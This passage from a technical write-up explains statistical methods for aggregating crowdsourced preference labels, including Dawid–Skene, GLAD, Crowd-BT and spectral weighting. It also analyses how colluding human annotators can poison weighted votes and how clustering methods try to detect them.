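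On the panel with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the weights are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. The best annotator outweighs the other two combined, so the panel's accuracy rises from 78.8% to 80%. An annotator who guesses at random has a weight of zero. One who is right only 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, so that person's vote for A counts as evidence for B.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

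Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer made errors in patient records, even when nobody knew the patient's true response. Preference data pose the same problem, with annotators in place of observers.

In the Dawid–Skene model, each comparison $n$ has a hidden label, A or B, which is its right answer. A share $\pi_A$ of comparisons have the label A and the rest have B. Each annotator $j$ has a confusion matrix $C_j$, where the entry $C_j(k,l)$ is the probability of voting $l$ when the right answer is $k$. For example, an annotator might have

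$$C_j = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row applies when A is right and the second when B is right. If A is the response on the left of the screen, this annotator favours the left. Their vote for A multiplies the odds on A by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, while their vote for B multiplies the odds on B by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A single accuracy of 0.75 would give both votes the same strength.

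The model also assumes conditional independence, so once we know the hidden label, one annotator's vote doesn't help predict another's. Random assignment makes honest votes independent on any particular comparison, but the model's assumption is stronger because it ignores every difference between comparisons except the label.

If we knew the labels, we could count each annotator's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could calculate the labels with weights like those above. Expectation–maximisation (EM) alternates between the two. The expectation step takes the current error rates and calculates the probability $t_n(k)$ that $k$ is the right answer to comparison $n$:

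$$t_n(k) = \frac{\pi_k\prod_j C_j(k, v_{nj})}{\sum_{k'}\pi_{k'}\prod_j C_j(k', v_{nj})}$$

Here $v_{nj}$ is annotator $j$'s vote, and the product covers everyone who voted on that comparison. The maximisation step then recalculates the error rates, counting each comparison as partly A and partly B according to those probabilities:

$$C_j(k,l) = \frac{\sum_{n:\,v_{nj}=l} t_n(k)}{\sum_{n} t_n(k)}, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n t_n(k)$$

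The sums for $C_j$ cover only the comparisons that annotator $j$ judged, while $N$ is the total number of comparisons. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene described the method as "slow but sure", but it can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) therefore stresses the choice of starting point.

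### One round by hand

The arithmetic is shorter in the one-coin version of the model, in which each annotator has a single accuracy $p_j$ whichever answer is right. This version suits comparisons well if the developer randomises which response comes first, because A and B then differ only in position. We can also fix $\pi_A$ at one half. Suppose five annotators, V to Z, judge six comparisons:

| Comparison | V | W | X | Y | Z | Chance that A is right, at the start | After one round |
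|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | A | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | B | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | B | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | B | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 5 | A | A | A | B | A | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 6 | B | B | A | A | A | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The starting probabilities are the shares of votes for A. In the maximisation step, we estimate each annotator's accuracy as the average probability that their votes are right. V and W both voted with a majority of four on the first five comparisons and with the minority of two on the sixth, so each has an accuracy of $(5 \times 0.8 + 0.4)/6 = 0.73$. X dissented alone twice, and each of those votes has a 0.2 probability of being right, so X's accuracy is $(2 \times 0.2 + 3 \times 0.8 + 0.6)/6 = 0.57$. Y's accuracy is also 0.57. Z dissented alone only once and has an accuracy of 0.67.

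We convert these accuracies to weights for the expectation step: 1.01 each for V and W, 0.27 each for X and Y, and 0.69 for Z. On comparison 6, the two votes for B total 2.02 and the three votes for A total 1.23. The difference is 0.79, so the odds on B are $e^{0.79}$, or 2.2 to 1, and the probability that B is right is 0.69. One round reverses the majority's answer, and a second raises the probability of B to 0.95.

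If the rounds continue, the estimated accuracies of V and W approach 1, while those of X and Y fall to 0.5. Six comparisons are far too few to justify such confidence. V and W never disagreed, so the model fits their votes best when both are perfect, but two people copying from each other would produce the same votes.

The example also shows that when the model is fitted only to votes, an annotator's "accuracy" measures how well their votes fit the pattern of agreement among the others. This suits preference data if the right answer is defined as whatever most honest annotators would say. However, the model then gives a low weight both to an annotator with unusual tastes and to an expert who keeps noticing errors that everyone else misses.

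### What the model needs

The annotators' accuracies can be estimated from their votes only if their comparisons overlap. Let $c_j = 2p_j - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for someone who guesses. For two independent annotators, the share of comparisons on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is $c_1c_2$ on average. If they agree 68% of the time, $c_1c_2 = 0.36$. Both could have an accuracy of 0.8, or one could be perfect and the other right 68% of the time, and more votes from these two would not distinguish between these cases.

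A third annotator adds two more agreement rates, which makes three equations for three unknowns. If the third agrees with each of the first two 62% of the time, then

$$c_1^2 = \frac{(c_1c_2)(c_1c_3)}{c_2c_3} = \frac{0.36\times 0.24}{0.24} = 0.36$$

so $c_1$ is 0.6 or −0.6, and the first annotator's accuracy is 0.8 or 0.2. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar result for full confusion matrices. Three annotators who label enough of the same items can be sufficient, provided none of them votes in a way that is unrelated to the right answer.

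There are two solutions for $c_1$ because reversing every hidden label and replacing every accuracy $p_j$ with $1-p_j$ doesn't change the probability of the votes. More votes can't rule out the reversed solution, so we need some other information. The usual assumption is that annotators are right more often than not, and starting from vote shares, as in the example, builds this in. Knowing that one particular annotator does better than chance also rules out the reversed solution.

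A set of known answers can also help determine the annotators' error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid–Skene model to combine labels from two language models, which are too few for votes alone to determine the error rates. It started EM from 400 human annotations and added smoothing terms that favoured correct answers.

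Each annotator also has to cast enough votes on shared comparisons. In the running example, five votes on each of the 1,000 flagged comparisons make 5,000 votes, or 25 for each of the 200 annotators. Each annotator judges 45 other comparisons, but nobody else votes on those, so they provide no information about reliability in this model. Any two annotators share half a comparison on average. The estimate of one annotator's accuracy therefore depends on votes from about 80 others, whose accuracies are just as uncertain.

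Even if the developer knew the right answer to all 25, an estimated accuracy near 0.7 would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{25}} = 0.092$$

or about 9 percentage points. Two annotators whose true accuracy is 0.7 could easily get estimates of 0.61 and 0.79. Their weights would be 0.45 and 1.33, so one would have three times as much influence as the other purely by luck. Halving the standard error would take 100 shared votes per person. A full confusion matrix makes this worse, because it divides the 25 votes between comparisons where A is right and those where B is right. Each error rate then rests on about 12 votes and has a standard error of about 13 points.

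Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, examined how weights perform when the accuracies are estimates. An annotator who has been right on ten out of ten known answers would have an infinite log-odds weight, which would override everyone else. They suggest adding imaginary earlier votes, $\alpha$ right and $\beta$ wrong, to the $k$ right answers out of $m$:

$$\hat w_j = \ln\frac{\alpha + k}{\beta + m - k}$$

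With one imaginary right vote and one imaginary wrong vote, the weight after ten right out of ten is $\ln 11$, or 2.40. A developer who expects most annotators to have an accuracy near 0.7 could use 14 imaginary right votes and 6 wrong ones. An annotator with 15 right out of 25 would then have a weight of 0.59, compared with 0.41 without imaginary votes, and one with 20 right would have 1.13 instead of 1.39, so luck would matter less.

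In simulations with five voters, they compared log-odds weights with a cruder weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. When they chose accuracies for which the crude weight did badly, log-odds weights did best from about 13 known answers per voter. When they drew accuracies at random between 0 and 1, log-odds weights without the imaginary votes needed about 60 known answers per voter to overtake the crude ones. Both tests used known answers to estimate accuracy. Estimates from votes alone would need more data, and the running example has only 25 votes per person.

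### Adding difficulty and reward scores

Dawid and Skene's conditional independence assumption fails when some comparisons are harder than others. In the earlier mix, honest accuracy is 0.95 on half the comparisons and 0.55 on the other half, for an average of 0.75. If errors were independent given only the label, two annotators would both be wrong 6.25% of the time. They are actually both wrong 10.25% of the time, because they tend to make errors on the same comparisons. The model therefore gives their agreement too much weight. A 4–1 vote is right 96% of the time if accuracy is 0.75 on every comparison, but only 65% of the time on a comparison where honest accuracy is 0.55.

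GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties, gives each comparison a difficulty of its own, as Khetan and Oh's model does. In the notation of Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, the probability that annotator $j$ is right on comparison $n$ is

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(\alpha_j\beta_n)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the annotator's ability and $1/\beta_n$ is the difficulty of the comparison. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when $\beta_n = 1$ and 55% of the time when $\beta_n = 0.1$.

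The log-odds of being right are $\alpha_j\beta_n$, so difficulty multiplies all the weights on a comparison by the same number. Once the abilities are fixed, it cannot change which answer wins. It does lower the model's confidence on near-ties. It also affects the ability estimates, because dissent on a hard comparison lowers an annotator's estimated ability less than dissent on an easy one. The model needs an extra parameter for every comparison, which in the running example means estimating 1,000 difficulties from five votes each.

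Crowd-BT uses the Bradley–Terry scores to do a similar job. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, designed it for ranking objects such as documents or images. If A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that annotator $j$ picks A is

$$P_j(A \text{ beats } B) = \eta_j\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-\eta_j)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

where $\eta_j$ is the annotator's reliability. At $\eta_j = 1$ this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, at 0.5 the annotator is tossing a coin, and at 0 the annotator reverses every preference. Fitting the formula produces scores and reliabilities together. It handles near-ties without a separate difficulty, because when the two scores are equal the probability is one half for everyone, and no vote counts against an annotator's reliability.

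It also limits how far a surprising vote can move the scores. In the Bradley–Terry example with a gap of 2 in favour of A, a vote for B produced a slope of size 0.88. Under Crowd-BT, the slope is 0.43 if the annotator's reliability is 0.9, and 0.05 if it is 0.6. With a gap of 4, the Bradley–Terry slope rises to 0.98, but the Crowd-BT slope for an annotator with reliability 0.9 falls to 0.12, because annotator error is now the more likely explanation for the vote. This protects the scores against isolated false votes, but also makes it harder for one careful annotator to correct a badly wrong score.

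Ranking studies can ask about the same document many times, but in preference data for language models, most responses appear in only a few comparisons. The scores would therefore have to come from the reward model instead of a separate estimate for each response. A developer could then judge annotators partly by how well the reward model predicts their votes, which would use the 45 comparisons per person that nobody else judges. The method would be weakest on the most influential comparisons, because the reward model's predictions there depend heavily on the votes the developer wants to check.

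### Spectral weights

The spectral meta-learner gets its weights from a single matrix calculation instead of repeated rounds. It codes each vote as +1 for A or −1 for B and calculates how strongly each pair of annotators' votes vary together. If A and B are right equally often, the covariance between annotators $i$ and $j$ is $(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$, which is the product $c_ic_j$ from the three-annotator example. A table of such products has one dominant pattern, its leading eigenvector $v$, whose entries are roughly proportional to $2p_j - 1$. The combined label is

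$$\hat y_n = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_j v_j\, x_{nj}\Big)$$

where $x_{nj}$ is annotator $j$'s vote.

These weights rise linearly with accuracy, whereas log-odds weights rise ever more steeply as accuracy approaches 1. An annotator at 0.9 gets four times the weight of one at 0.6, so five annotators at 0.6 can outvote one at 0.9, which they can't do with log-odds weights. This lowers the panel's accuracy only from 90% to 89.9%. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that linear weights never lower accuracy by more than one sixteenth, or 6.25 percentage points, compared with log-odds weights when the annotators' accuracies are known.

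Chhan and colleagues' system, Crowd-PrefRL, applies spectral weights to preferences between clips of a simulated robot's movements. They simulated users with varying amounts of randomness, short-sightedness and accidental error, most with error rates between 15% and 40%. They then had random crowds of 7, 11 and 15 users, 100 of each size, judge clips of a robot learning to walk. The spectral labels were more accurate than majority labels in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than 4 percentage points. The advantage was larger when users' error rates differed more. In nearly all crowds, the spectral labels were also more accurate than the best single user's.

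To test whether a few points of accuracy mattered, Chhan and colleagues trained agents on three movement tasks using two crowds of 15. They chose one crowd in which the spectral labels were about 4 points more accurate, and agents trained on those labels performed better on all three tasks. The benefit was minimal with the other crowd, which they chose so that the two methods were about equally accurate. They suggest that small gains compound because better early labels lead to a better reward model for later rounds. For each result, they dropped the best two and worst two of ten runs and averaged the other six.

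In a third experiment, 11 of 15 simulated users wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly, and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the users' weights separated the two groups, with the boundary near zero. A negative weight counts each of a user's votes for the other answer, so a sincere minority can push the robot away from the behaviour they want. Once the robot had learned to do both, the groups stopped disagreeing and the weights no longer separated them.

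Crowd-PrefRL requires every user to judge every comparison. In the running example, only five of 200 annotators judge each one, so 97.5% of the vote table would be empty. Ibrahim and colleagues report that a related eigenvector method can do badly with incomplete data. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, each of 164 annotators labelled about 49 of the 800 items on average. The eigenvector method was wrong 49% of the time, compared with 10% for majority voting and 7% for Dawid–Skene.

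### Majority, weighted vote and Dawid–Skene compared

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, compared three ways of combining votes, using three, five or seven votes per item. He simulated 1,500 items with yes-or-no labels and 12 annotators: five experts (accuracy 0.85 to 0.97), five mediocre annotators (0.58 to 0.72) and two adversarial ones (0.35 to 0.50). In a second version, he replaced the adversarial pair with two more mediocre annotators. The table shows the share of labels each method recovered, averaged over 60 runs.

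| Annotators | Votes per item | Majority | Weighted vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two adversarial | 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% |
| Two adversarial | 5 | 87.3% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| Two adversarial | 7 | 91.0% | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| None adversarial | 3 | 85.4% | 85.4% | 88.7% |
| None adversarial | 5 | 91.1% | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| None adversarial | 7 | 94.2% | 94.2% | 97.2% |

When some annotators were adversarial, Dawid–Skene with three votes was slightly more accurate than a majority of five, and with five votes it was more accurate than a majority of seven. In that setting, a developer who already records who cast each vote could use Dawid–Skene to collect two fewer votes per item without losing accuracy.

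The weighted vote did badly because of how it set its weights, so its poor performance isn't evidence against log-odds weights. Each annotator's weight started at 1, rose by 0.1 for each vote that agreed with the result, up to a maximum of 2, and fell by 0.1 for each vote that disagreed. Anyone who agreed more often than not drifted to the maximum, so experts and mediocre annotators both ended with a median weight of 2. With three votes per item, even the adversarial annotators had a median of 1.9. A real system for classifying retail products had used this rule, and Beskorovainyi recommends Dawid–Skene or log-odds weights instead where accuracy matters most.

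He also trained classifiers on the combined labels. With five votes per item, the more accurate type of classifier scored 0.970 after majority voting, 0.971 after the weighted vote and 0.988 after Dawid–Skene, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.997 with perfect labels. For a simpler type, the choice of method changed the score by less than 0.01, because label errors were not its main limitation.

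These conditions favoured Dawid–Skene. The simulated annotators made independent errors and every item was equally hard, as the model assumes. With five votes per item, each of the 12 annotators judged 625 items, compared with 25 shared comparisons per annotator in the running example.

Real data give a less consistent picture. Ueda and colleagues took four datasets with ten or 20 labels per item and tested the methods on random subsets of the labels:

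| Task | Labels per item | Majority | Dawid–Skene | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2 | 76.9% | 75.7% | 78.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 5 | 84.5% | 89.9% | 89.4% |
| Order of two events | 2 | 78.9% | 84.2% | 83.5% |
| Order of two events | 5 | 89.4% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Meaning of a word in context | 5 | 99.2% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Sentiment | 5 | 93.3% | 93.8% | 93.4% |

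Dawid–Skene gained 5.4 points on the first task and 3.5 on the second with five labels per item. Both datasets included people who answered many questions with about 50% accuracy, and giving less weight to a prolific guesser improves many labels at once. On the other two tasks, Dawid–Skene gained half a point or lost slightly. With two labels per item, it did worse than majority voting on the first task. GLAD's difficulty estimates helped in that case, but with five labels GLAD was no better than Dawid–Skene on the first two tasks. The answers in all four tasks depend less on taste than a choice between two chatbot responses does, so the results don't show how well these methods would recover a majority preference.

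### When weighting gains little

If all annotators are equally accurate, their log-odds weights are equal and the weighted vote is the same as a simple majority vote. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the exact conditions under which the two also agree when accuracies differ. With three annotators, weighting can change a result only if the most accurate annotator's weight exceeds the sum of the other two. If those two have accuracies of 0.7, the third's must be above 0.845.

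With five voters, smaller differences in accuracy can change the result, but the benefit may still be tiny. Suppose half the annotators in the pool have an accuracy of 0.8 and half 0.6, and the developer knows which are which. A plain majority of five random voters is right 83.7% of the time, and the best weights raise this to 86.4%. A plain majority of seven would reach 87.4% without any record of who is reliable. If the two accuracies are 0.75 and 0.65 instead, the best weights gain only 0.2 points. They change the result only when two of the better annotators disagree with three of the worse ones, and in those splits the two sides are almost equally likely to be right.

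Those gains assume perfect knowledge of each annotator's accuracy. In the example with 0.75 and 0.65, accuracies vary around the average by 5 points, but an estimate from 25 shared votes has a standard error of about 9 points. Most of the variation in the estimates would be due to chance, and weighting by them could easily lose more than the 0.2 points it might gain. With 0.8 and 0.6, accuracies vary by 10 points, so the estimates carry some information, but the developer would have to shrink them heavily towards the average.

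Weighting helps most when a few prolific annotators are guessing, because developers can soon detect this from their records. Comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree because their tastes differ benefit least. Weighting by reliability also relies on an annotator's past votes predicting the next one, and colluders have a strong incentive to make theirs misleading.

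## How colluders can mislead models that weight annotators

In a plain majority vote, colluders' influence on a comparison depends only on their share of its votes. Weighting the votes makes their influence also depend on their records, which they can improve by agreeing with one another or by answering most comparisons honestly.

### Agreement that looks like accuracy

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that annotators make errors independently. Under that assumption, two annotators who nearly always agree are probably both accurate, because their errors would rarely coincide. Colluders coordinate their errors, so their agreement is not evidence of accuracy, but the model still rates them as more accurate because of it.

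Suppose two colluders, C1 and C2, and three honest annotators, H1 to H3, judge eight comparisons. The right answer to all eight is A, but the model has no access to the right answers. Each annotator gets six right.

| Comparisons | C1 | C2 | H1 | H2 | H3 | Chance that A is right, at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | A | A | A | A | B | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
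| 2 and 5 | A | A | A | B | A | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 3 and 6 | A | A | B | A | A | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 7 and 8 | B | B | A | A | A | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

A plain majority picks A every time. The one-coin model starts from the same vote shares but estimates an accuracy of $(6 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.4)/8 = 0.70$ for each colluder and only $(4 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 0.6)/8 = 0.60$ for each honest annotator. The colluders score higher because they make the same errors, so each error gets 40% of the votes, while an honest annotator's error gets only 20%. The weights are 0.85 and 0.41, so the two colluders' total of 1.69 exceeds the three honest annotators' 1.22 and reverses comparisons 7 and 8. Further rounds push the colluders' estimated accuracy towards 1 and everyone else's towards 0.5, where the weight is zero, so the two colluders end up deciding every label.

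Larger panels can have the same problem. Suppose 15 honest annotators with an accuracy of 0.7 and two colluders judge every comparison, and the colluders always cast the same vote, which is unrelated to the right answer. If the model's inferred answers follow the honest consensus, the second colluder's vote has a probability of one half. If they follow the colluders' votes, that vote is certain, which doubles the probability of the data on each comparison. The honest annotators' agreement favors the first set of answers, but it contributes a factor of only 1.96 on average. The model therefore fits the data slightly better when it rates the colluders as perfectly accurate and the other 15 as guessing. EM would probably not reach that solution if it started from vote shares, which are close to the honest consensus, so much of the protection comes from the starting point.

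Ueda and colleagues ran an experiment that nearly isolates the effect of coordination. They added two kinds of harmful worker to their four datasets. Each spammer picked labels at random, while the colluders all submitted the same randomly chosen label for each task. Both kinds answered every task, and the researchers added more until they supplied half of all the labels. Dawid–Skene and GLAD were consistently robust to the spammers. Against the colluders, both lost a lot of accuracy on all four datasets, as did majority voting.

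Half the labels is a very large share, but a few people were enough to supply it. The dataset about whether one sentence follows from another had ten labels per item from 164 workers, so ten colluders who answered everything could supply as many labels as all the honest workers, although they were under 6% of the workforce. Ueda and colleagues improved all three methods by dividing each vote by the estimated probability that the worker would answer that task, which reduces the influence of people who answer everything. The colluders were easy to discount because each honest worker had judged only a small share of the items. Colluders with ordinary workloads would not stand out this way.

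Random assignment protects better in the running example. When a colluder joins a panel of five, the other four voters include another colluder only about a third of the time. Honest votes therefore mostly determine each colluder's record, so colluders have to agree with honest annotators to get good records.

### Honest answers that earn weight

A colluder in the running example has 25 shared votes, all on flagged comparisons. If he lies on all 25, his record will be bad and his weight will be low or negative. To keep a good record, he has to answer most of them honestly, so weighting limits how much colluders can lie. If each of the 20 colluders lies twice, they cast 40 false votes instead of 500.

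But each of those 40 votes may count for more. Suppose colluders cast a tenth of the votes on a group of target comparisons and lie on all of them. Honest annotators have an accuracy of 0.7, each comparison gets five votes, and the developer uses log-odds weights. The result depends on how accurate the colluders have appeared elsewhere:

| Colluders' apparent accuracy | Weight relative to an honest annotator | Wrong labels on the targets |
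|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 26.7% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 29.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 42.7% |

Colluders with average records do as much damage as they would in a plain majority vote. If their recorded accuracy is 0.8, two of them can outvote three honest annotators. Above about 0.845, one colluder and one mistaken honest annotator can outvote the other three, and the error rate jumps. At 0.9, the error rate on targeted comparisons is higher with five votes than the 37% the developer would get with one.

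Colluders have a harder time reaching an accuracy of 0.9 when records are short. Two lies among 25 shared votes would lower an expected accuracy of 0.9 to 0.83, which removes most of the advantage, while two lies among 500 would barely change it. Longer records make the weights more precise, which helps against careless annotators, but they also reduce the effect of a few lies on a colluder's estimated accuracy. A lie that succeeds doesn't lower that estimate, because the model compares votes with its own estimate of the right answer. Instead, the model lowers its accuracy estimates for the honest annotators who were outvoted.

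*Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared eight methods of combining votes on two real datasets. In one, workers judged whether two product listings describe the same item, and in the other, whether a tweet is positive. In the targeted test, simulated malicious workers lied about a fifth of the product pairs or a tenth of the tweets and told the truth about everything else. They didn't need to know how anyone else had voted.

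As the share of malicious workers grew, overall accuracy tended to rise because these workers contributed so many correct answers, but accuracy on the targeted tasks fell. A developer who checked only average label quality would have seen an improvement. Dawid–Skene and a related Bayesian method kept high overall accuracy but suffered most on the targeted tasks. This surprised the researchers, since Dawid–Skene had been one of the two most resilient methods when malicious workers lied about everything. Increasing the share of targeted tasks eventually made the attackers easier to discount, so in this setting the model gave the least protection when attackers lied on only a few tasks.

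The two most resilient methods in the targeted test were a neural network that doesn't explicitly estimate each worker's reliability and a variant of majority voting that penalises workers for their part in disputed answers. Neither is necessarily a good choice for preference data. With only three votes per task, the neural network did slightly worse than Dawid–Skene against workers who always lied, and three to five votes is the realistic range for preference comparisons.

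Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, examined a much better informed attacker, who could see every honest label and knew that the developer was using Dawid–Skene. They used the same two datasets and a third, in which workers judged whether a smile in a photograph was genuine. The attacker used an optimisation procedure to choose the malicious workers' answers, aiming to change as many final labels as possible while keeping those workers' estimated reliability high. When 27% of workers were malicious, nearly half of the labels in the smile dataset changed. Two malicious workers giving 250 answers each, alongside 64 honest workers, changed more than 10% of the labels in that dataset.

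Workers who contradicted the consensus on every question had very little effect, because the model assigned them very low reliability. It assigned the disguised workers high reliability compared with the honest ones. On the tweets, which had 20 honest labels each, even the disguised attack changed at most about 2% of labels. The smile photographs had about eight labels each, and people may also have found them harder to judge.

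These figures are best read as a worst case. Colluders on a private platform can't normally see other people's answers. When Miao and colleagues let the attacker see only some of the items, the attack worked less well, though still better than random or contrary answers. Miao and colleagues also counted changed labels instead of wrong ones, and Tahmasebian and colleagues object that some changes may have corrected earlier mistakes.

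Weighted averages of numerical ratings have a similar weakness. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked a method that gives more weight to workers whose ratings lie close to the average. The method is circular in the same way as Dawid–Skene, because workers who pull the average towards their own ratings end up closer to it and so gain weight. In a dataset of 700 documents scored for sentiment from −100 to 100, the attack with 10% malicious workers raised the average error, measured as squared distance, to 93.69. This corresponds to a typical shift of just under 10 points on the 200-point scale.

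### Why the reported limits differ

Studies disagree widely about how many adversaries a weighted method can tolerate. Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, put the limit at around a third of the pool. They simulated 40 ordinary workers with about 60% accuracy and five experts with about 85%, then added up to 40 adversaries with about 15%. Weighted majority voting became less accurate than plain majority voting when adversaries made up about 30% of the pool. Two of three probabilistic methods, which calculated the chance that each label was right, kept their accuracy until adversaries made up about 35%, although their results became more erratic from run to run.

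The weighted vote failed partly because its weights could never be negative. Each worker's weight was the share of past questions on which the worker had agreed with the result, so an adversary with an accuracy of 0.15 had a weight of 0.15, whereas the log-odds weight would be −1.73. The weights also depended on the vote's own results. With the average accuracies in this simulation, and ignoring differences in difficulty, a random vote from the pool is right less than half the time once adversaries make up more than about 27% of it. The consensus then tends to be wrong, the adversaries agree with it, and their weights rise. A plain vote has no such feedback, which would explain why it did better.

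The probabilistic methods also had the advantage of access to the experts, at five times the price of an ordinary worker, when confidence in a label was still too low after the available workers had answered. Some of these methods' resilience may therefore have come from people known to be reliable rather than from the statistics.

Tahmasebian and colleagues found somewhat higher limits for malicious workers who lied about everything. Dawid–Skene remained accurate with small numbers of them, and its accuracy collapsed only when they made up 40% to 50% of the workforce. Honest workers in those datasets were right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary workers in Burke and Klein's simulation, so it took more liars to overturn the consensus.

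A developer cannot use any of these limits to determine how many selective colluders a weighted vote can withstand. The adversaries in Burke and Klein's simulation made mistakes independently and on every kind of question, which gives a model the best possible chance of identifying them. Even if a model can withstand 35% of such adversaries, 3% who lie selectively and can see the other votes could still do serious damage. Measuring overall accuracy can also hide the damage. If colluders corrupt 80 of 10,000 labels, overall accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, so almost any method will appear robust.

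More votes per comparison helped in both studies that looked at redundancy. Tahmasebian and colleagues directly varied the number of answers per task and found that more answers made attacks harder. The number of tasks per worker made no significant difference, which suggests that a longer record for each worker is a poor substitute for more votes on the comparison.

### Searching the votes for groups

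If colluders vote together, their votes should be more alike than honest votes, and several methods search for this pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an extension of the Dawid–Skene model for annotators whose votes are dependent, for instance because they had the same training. It calculates how strongly each pair of annotators' votes vary together, puts these values in a matrix, and groups the annotators by spectral clustering, which uses the matrix's leading eigenvectors. It then estimates one collective answer for each group and combines these answers as if each came from one annotator. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, versions of majority voting and Dawid–Skene that accounted for the groups beat the ordinary versions.

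Counting C1 and C2 as one voter would solve the eight-comparison example. That voter would have the same record as each honest annotator, and A would win every comparison by three votes to one. The method only needs to identify which annotators vote together, so it doesn't have to decide who is honest.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) describes a method for identifying honest annotators from the rates at which annotators agree with one another. If honest annotators follow the Dawid–Skene model, a small number of underlying quantities accounts for all their agreement rates, and coordinated adversaries don't fit the pattern. The method divides the annotators into two clusters. To tell which cluster is honest, the developer must either assume that most annotators are honest or already trust one of them. The method also requires more than four distinct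 honest annotators when there are two possible answers. After identifying the suspected adversaries, it merges their answers into a single vote.

Ma and Olshevsky (2020) take a related approach in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*. Like the earlier three-annotator example, it uses the excess of agreements over disagreements between annotators $i$ and $j$, which is $c_ic_j$ on average. A table of these products has rank one, meaning that a single list of numbers generates the whole table. Many pairs share no comparisons, so the developer has to fill in missing entries, and colluders can make some of the observed entries arbitrarily wrong. Robust matrix completion tries to recover the list despite the corrupted entries. According to Traganitis and Giannakis, this method relies on most annotators being honest. It gives each annotator an appropriate weight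 without labeling anyone an adversary.

These methods work best against colluders who lie often. Traganitis and Giannakis simulated 60 annotators and 5,000 items, with each annotator judging about a fifth of the items. Some adversaries gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and behaved like ordinary annotators on the rest. Dawid–Skene stayed accurate until about 20% of annotators were adversaries and then became the least accurate method in the test, while the clustering method remained accurate. But when 30% of annotators were adversaries who corrupted only a small share of the items, the clustering method put everyone in one group and found no adversaries.

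In the same study's tests on six real datasets, adversaries corrupted either 50% or 90% of the items. Accuracy still dipped on some datasets when adversaries made up 10% of the pool, the share in the running example. The researchers suggest that their clustering step has trouble with groups of very unequal size. Robust matrix completion also did better against blatant attacks. When adversaries told the truth on the remaining items, its accuracy improved once they had corrupted more than about 60% of the data, perhaps because such heavy coordination is easier to detect.

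A short calculation shows why a handful of lies is hard to find. Suppose two colluders each have an accuracy of 0.8 on ordinary comparisons, so that $c = 0.6$, and lie together on a share $s$ of the comparisons they both judge. Their excess agreement is then $0.36(1-s) + s$. By comparing their votes with those of honest annotators, the model would estimate $c = 0.6(1-s) - s$ for each colluder, and so predict an excess agreement of $(0.6(1-s) - s)^2$ between them.

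| Share of joint lies | Excess agreement, actual | Excess agreement, predicted | Shared comparisons needed to see the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.04 | about 5 |
| 10% | 0.42 | 0.19 | about 60 |
| 2% | 0.37 | 0.32 | about 1,400 |

The last column gives the number of comparisons at which the difference equals two standard errors, if the developer already suspects this pair. In the running example, two annotators share half a comparison on average. If the developer looks only at a suspicious group of comparisons, the share of joint lies rises but there are fewer votes to examine. On 80 target comparisons with five votes each, pairs of colluders would vote on the same comparison only about eight times in total, across all 20 colluders.

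Better estimates of overall accuracy would not solve the problem either. A colluder who lies on 2% of comparisons is accurate on the other 98%, so even an excellent estimate of his overall accuracy would give him a high weight on the comparisons he lies about. The model needs an estimate of his accuracy on that kind of comparison. A developer could estimate a separate accuracy for each subject, but dividing 25 shared votes among several subjects would leave too few per subject for the estimates to be of much use.

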